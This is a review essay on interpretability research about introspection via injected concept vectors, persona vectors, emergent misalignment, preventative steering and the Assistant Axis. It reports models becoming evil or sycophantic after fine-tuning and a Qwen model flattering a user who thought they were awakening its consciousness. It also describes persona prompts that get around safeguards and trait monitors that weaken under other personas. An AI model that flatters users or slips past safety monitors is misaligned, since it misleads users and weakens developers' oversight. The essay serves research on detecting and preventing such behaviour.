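Gemma's base model produced reports of a detected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not a thought had been injected. To find when this changes, Macar and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, the model still could not distinguish injected trials from normal ones. The ability appeared at the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

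The researchers confirmed this with their own training runs. The detection rate was 14.4 points above the false positive rate after preference training on 5,000 pairs, but 13.5 points below it after fine-tuning on only the better replies. No particular subject in the data was necessary, so the model doesn't seem to learn the skill from examples about introspection. The researchers don't know why comparing replies has this effect, but it may help the model form a firm default "No", which an injection can then override. The main gate's characteristic response is much weaker in the base model, which fits this idea.

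Training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers suppressed activity related to refusal in Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength than in the main experiments. The rate at which the model both detected and correctly named the injected concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Ordinary tests may therefore underestimate what a model can detect, though some of the gain comes with more false reports.

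Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injections. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, up from 7.9%, and named 71.2% of the concepts. It had no false positives. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 85.5%, so the activations of small models contain enough information to detect injections.

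The training may have installed a new detector for one kind of vector, so the trained models' ability to detect vectors doesn't show that they could introspect beforehand. In Gemma 2 9B, the trained detector worked on vectors that pointed in similar directions to those in the training data and missed nearly all the others. The circuit in Gemma3-27B, which did not receive this training, responds to a much wider range of directions. Detection also didn't help the trained models resist steering, as vectors that steer towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 points more often than before the training.

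However, trained detectors are useful for checking a test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses one as a known positive, to check that its measure registers the ability when it is present. The detector scored 5.15, where 0 means that injected and clean trials are indistinguishable and each unit is one standard deviation of separation. If an ordinary model then scores near zero, an insensitive test is less likely to be the reason.

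### A correct report by another route

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe another way to misread a correct report. When an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model then describes that state correctly, the change may have caused the description directly, without the model drawing on the state, which they call causal bypassing. For example, training a model to take risks might separately teach it to call itself risk-seeking.

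Naming an injected concept is especially prone to this problem, because the vector makes the model more likely to say the word anyway. Morris and Plunkett first thought that detecting an injection avoided it, because a vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of receiving an injection. They became less sure after a reader suggested that a steered model might say "yes" only because that answer leads to mentioning the concept.

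A fair amount of evidence now counts against this explanation, besides Lindsey's test in which Opus 4.1 could choose its own topic after a "no". Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections when Macar and colleagues penalized any mention of a concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, ending the injection before the reply left detection almost unchanged, although it weakened the model's tendency to mention the concept. These results make the explanation unlikely but don't rule it out, because traces of the concept remain in what the model has stored.

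### Whether an anomaly detector is enough

The circuit study rules out several mundane explanations. The reports don't come from a general bias towards answering "yes", and the length of the injected vector doesn't explain them either, so the circuit is more than the simple alarm that Singh and colleagues describe.

The circuit study by Macar and colleagues doesn't answer the critics' main objection. It describes the mechanism as anomaly detection, which is what the critics propose. A circuit can combine hundreds of thousands of signals and still represent nothing about the model's own processing. The gates also respond to ordinary negative answers, which suggests that they are part of the model's general machinery for saying "no". This would help explain why steered models sometimes agree that they have hands.

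Macar and colleagues found the circuit in Gemma-3-27B, the same model that mistook the obsessive prompt for an injection in nearly half the trials. The two teams used different layers and prompts, so the same circuit may not have been responsible. Measuring the gates while the model reads the obsessive prompt could test this. If the prompt suppresses them as an injection does, the circuit detects oddness in general. If they stay active, it distinguishes altered activations from strange text, at least in that case. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) studies the same distinction in models that process images, by having them report separately what they see and what thought they detect.

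Even a clear result would leave open the question of second-order representation. Singh and colleagues suggest testing whether the signal covers different kinds of abnormal processing, and whether the model uses it for anything besides the report, such as hedging an answer when its processing has gone wrong. Rivera and Africa's trained detectors did badly on both counts, but the circuit in Gemma3-27B was not trained for detection, so it could do better.

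The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use the word for accurate reports that depend on internal states and that outsiders couldn't make without special access, and they explicitly don't claim second-order monitoring. The replications support a limited and unreliable form of introspection in this sense. Introspection remains unproven under Lindsey's own fourth criterion, which requires the model to represent its state as its own.

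## Persona vectors: experiments on character traits

Lindsey asked models about their internal states, but Chen, Arditi and their co-authors tested their persona vectors by how the models behaved. Their results are therefore evidence about the models' character, not their self-knowledge.

### From a description to a vector

The method needs only the name of a trait and a description of it in ordinary language. Anthropic automated the rest. According to *Steering at the Source* and to Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, the procedure works as follows:

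1. Software writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The software also writes 20 questions that give the trait a chance to show.
2. The model answers every question under every prompt, which produces 200 replies.
3. A second language model, the judge, scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The researchers drop replies that don't match their prompt.
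4. They average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies, separately for each layer. They then subtract the average for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it.

This gives one persona vector per layer, and the researchers used the layer where steering worked best. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that was layer 20 of 28 for most traits, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was layer 16. They focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information), and ran further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

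The written description and the judge's score define "evil" here. The judge is instructed to assess whether a reply actively seeks to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. One test question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty as an example of an evil answer.

The prompts further narrow what an evil vector represents. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil replies used to build their own vectors into four kinds, taken from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm out of wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Few replies involved wounded pride or idealism, partly because of what the prompts asked for. A vector built from such replies probably represents cruelty and selfish manipulation better than it represents fanaticism.

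### Inducing a trait and seeing it coming

Adding a persona vector produced the expected behaviour. The "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the "sycophancy" vector made it flatter the user, and the "hallucination" vector made it make things up. This is good evidence that the vectors affect the traits rather than merely accompany them. However, *Steering at the Source* found that intensifying a trait made the text incoherent sooner, and more abruptly, than suppressing it did.

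To test whether the vectors could predict a trait before it appeared in a reply, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. They paired these prompts with different questions and measured the model's activations just before it replied. Activations far along the "evil" vector tended to precede evil replies, and the same held for the other two main traits. However, the prompts told the model how to behave, so the measurements may have reflected the instruction rather than a change in character. A harder test is a conversation in which the model's character shifts without anyone asking for it.

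Monitoring may also become less reliable once such a shift has happened. Researchers normally extract vectors while the model is in its default assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) repeated the extraction while the model played other personas and found that the model encoded the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently from one persona to the next. The vectors also differed in how well they steered the model and detected the trait. A monitor built on the default assistant could therefore work worst when the model has taken on another persona, which is when developers most need it.

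### Forecasting what training data will do

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in unintended ways. A model that learns one bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become evil in many unrelated situations, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. The persona study reproduced this with several datasets. One dataset's only fault was wrong answers to maths problems, yet models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate.

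The researchers wanted to predict such changes before training. For each training example, they measured how much further the reply in the data lay along the persona vector than the reply the model would have written itself. Anthropic calls this the projection difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training reply lies at 7 along the "sycophancy" vector and the model's own reply lies at 2. The difference is 5, so the example should make the model more sycophantic. The same example would have little effect on a model whose own replies already lie at 7.

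This measure was a good predictor of the traits each of the study's datasets would induce. The researchers also tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. They trained models on the examples with the highest projection difference, on those with the lowest, and on a random sample. Models trained on the high-scoring examples showed more of the trait than those trained on the random sample, and models trained on the low-scoring examples typically showed less.

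The pattern held even after a language-model judge removed every example that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples also looked harmless to people. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the "sycophancy" vector, and replies to vague questions promoted hallucination, perhaps because training on them rewards guessing what the user meant. Catching such data is probably the study's most useful result, since developers can already filter out openly bad examples by reading them. However, the experiment trained models on groups of examples from the extremes, so it is stronger evidence that the method can rank data in bulk than that it can judge a single conversation.

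### Why adding "evil" can leave a model less evil

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a harmful dataset, then subtracted the trait's vector whenever the model generated text. This suppressed the trait but made the model less capable. They then tried adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. They call this preventative steering and compare it to a vaccine.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the replies in the training data more likely. If those replies are evil, one effective adjustment is to shift the model's activations towards "evil" in general, and that shift remains after training. If the experimenter adds the "evil" vector during training, the activations are already shifted, so fine-tuning is less likely to build the shift into the parameters.

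Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model starts at 0 along the "evil" vector and is most likely to produce the training replies at 5. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model to 5. If the experimenter adds 5 throughout the training, the training does not shift the model, and it returns to 0 when the experimenter stops. If the experimenter adds 7, the training pushes the model back by 2, and it ends up at −2 when the experimenter stops.

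Grant and colleagues found signs of this opposite push when they measured which way training was pushing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training pushed them towards "evil" without the added vector, and in the opposite direction with it. After training on strongly evil replies, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil without preventative steering and 33.3 with it. On milder data, preventative steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3. The method also worked on a model that was already strongly evil, which scored 61 points lower after further training on evil data with preventative steering than without it.

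The protection depends on which vector is used. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a "sycophancy" vector left 95%. This is evidence against the idea that the model learns to be evil only when something disturbs its activations, since any vector should then protect it. The reversed push does not fully explain the protection either. When the researchers removed the part of the training signal that lay along the "evil" direction, preventative steering became weaker but still gave some protection.

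Preventative steering can also block harmless learning. Grant and colleagues made a version of the evil dataset in which every reply was in capital letters. The model's text was 99.4% capitals after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 50.8% with preventative steering. Stronger steering removed nearly all the evil behavior but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

### What prevention costs

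In September 2025, Chen and Arditi measured this kind of loss in a case where the training data were worth learning. A model that is fine-tuned on facts it doesn't know may learn the facts, but it may also learn to state things it is unsure of. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, with 20 differently worded questions and answers for each, then tested it with new wordings. They compared preventative steering with later subtraction, each at the strength that returned hallucination to its original level:

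| Treatment of the model | Steering strength | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning only | none | 93% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then subtraction | 2.0 | 37% |

Preventative steering kept about 84% of the improvement, and subtraction kept about 36%. Subtraction may lose more because the model needs some tendency to state unfamiliar things to recall the new facts. Subtraction also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of knowledge, while preventative steering largely preserved it.

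One reader of the original paper's graphs doubted that preventative steering does so little harm to general ability. The reader estimated that a strength of 1 reduced evil only from about 90% to 50%, while MMLU fell from about 58% to 50%. MMLU has changed little in other tests. Chen and Arditi found a negligible loss when they applied preventative steering to harmless medical data, including with the "evil" vector. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested the method on two Qwen models and one Llama model, and MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points as they increased the strength from 0 to 3. The objection still has force for "evil", because harmless data don't recreate the conditions the reader described, and Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested only sycophancy and hallucination.

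MMLU is also a weak test of damage. *Steering at the Source* steered models during generation and found that, for five of six personas, the MMLU score stayed within half a point even when the text had become incoherent. Tang and colleagues measured coherence separately and found that it didn't fall.

Tang and colleagues' other results are less favourable. Without steering, fine-tuning on trait data raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. With preventative steering at the highest strength, hallucination was still 70% or more in every model, and sycophancy was between 28% and 76%. Chen and Arditi eliminated the hallucination added by fine-tuning at less than half that strength, but they steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one. The training data also differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

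Tang and colleagues also found that preventative steering changed how often the models refused harmful requests. With the "hallucination" vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama and from 72.3% to 4.4% in the smaller Qwen model. Most of this fall came at steering strengths that hardly reduced hallucination. The steering may have been repairing damage from the fine-tuning, because training on hallucinated replies alone seemed to make the models refuse less often.

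With the "sycophancy" vector, the changes were smaller and went in different directions. Success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama but fell from 20% to 14% in the smaller Qwen model. The larger Qwen model showed no net change on HarmBench, but its compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes could be noise. A developer who checked only MMLU and the target trait would still have missed the large changes.

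The audit doesn't show whether subtracting the vectors later would have worked better, because Tang and colleagues subtracted them only from the original models, which had never learned the traits from harmful data.

### What a persona vector captures

Anthropic's researchers claim that developers can use persona vectors to monitor traits, predict how training will change them, and partly control them. They acknowledge that it is unclear why one vector serves all three purposes, since it comes only from replies that already show the trait. They suspect that a persona persists over many tokens, so a model that has just expressed one is likely to go on expressing it.

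A vector can induce a trait without fully representing it. A vector that fully represented sycophancy or humour should work about equally well on any task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that traits appeared much less strongly when the model wrote summaries or emails than in the setting the vectors came from. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits further and made the text less coherent.

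In their pretraining study, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest usable vectors from OLMo-3 could already steer the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Quite different directions can therefore induce the same trait, so successful steering doesn't show that a particular direction is the trait itself. In Apertus-8B, by contrast, "evil" vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant, although other traits carried over well.

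Steering does not work at all on some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* sorted 53 traits by how they responded to steering in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Many were already so strong that steering added little, including all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness. Steering had its largest effects on styles that post-training discourages, such as exaggeration and flattery.

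In gpt-oss-20b, the procedure couldn't produce an "evil" vector because the model refused to write the evil replies. The researchers instead extracted one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original model. At the best setting, the original then scored about 62 out of 100 for evil. Its remaining refusals often came partway through its written reasoning, after it identified that the reasoning was heading towards harm. The failure to extract a vector from the original model therefore didn't show that it lacked the direction. However, the audit did not compare its vectors with random ones, so some of its steering effects may not be specific to the trait.

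### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, again including Lindsey, extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and looked for the main way the resulting activations differed. In all three models, it was how closely the character resembled the default Assistant, with consultants and evaluators at the most similar end and ghosts and bards at the other.

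The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation as the default Assistant minus its average activation across the characters. Steering models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt other identities. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

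Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's character shifts without instructions to change. They had other language models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Drift typically followed messages that disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own processes, or demanded to know what its experience was like. The content of the latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well, but predicted the change from its previous position poorly. Drift therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user writes, and less on how far the model has already drifted.

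In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but later told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The researchers replayed the conversation with activation capping, which raises the activations to a set point on the axis whenever they fall below it. This time, Qwen kept hedging. Capping also cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around safeguards. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of ability. Anthropic concludes that post-training ties these models only loosely to the Assistant character.

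Distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful replies, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The axis can show that a model has left its usual character, but developers need other evidence to tell which character has replaced it. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single direction captures the whole Assistant persona, and suspect that the model's parameters store parts of it that never appear explicitly in the activations.
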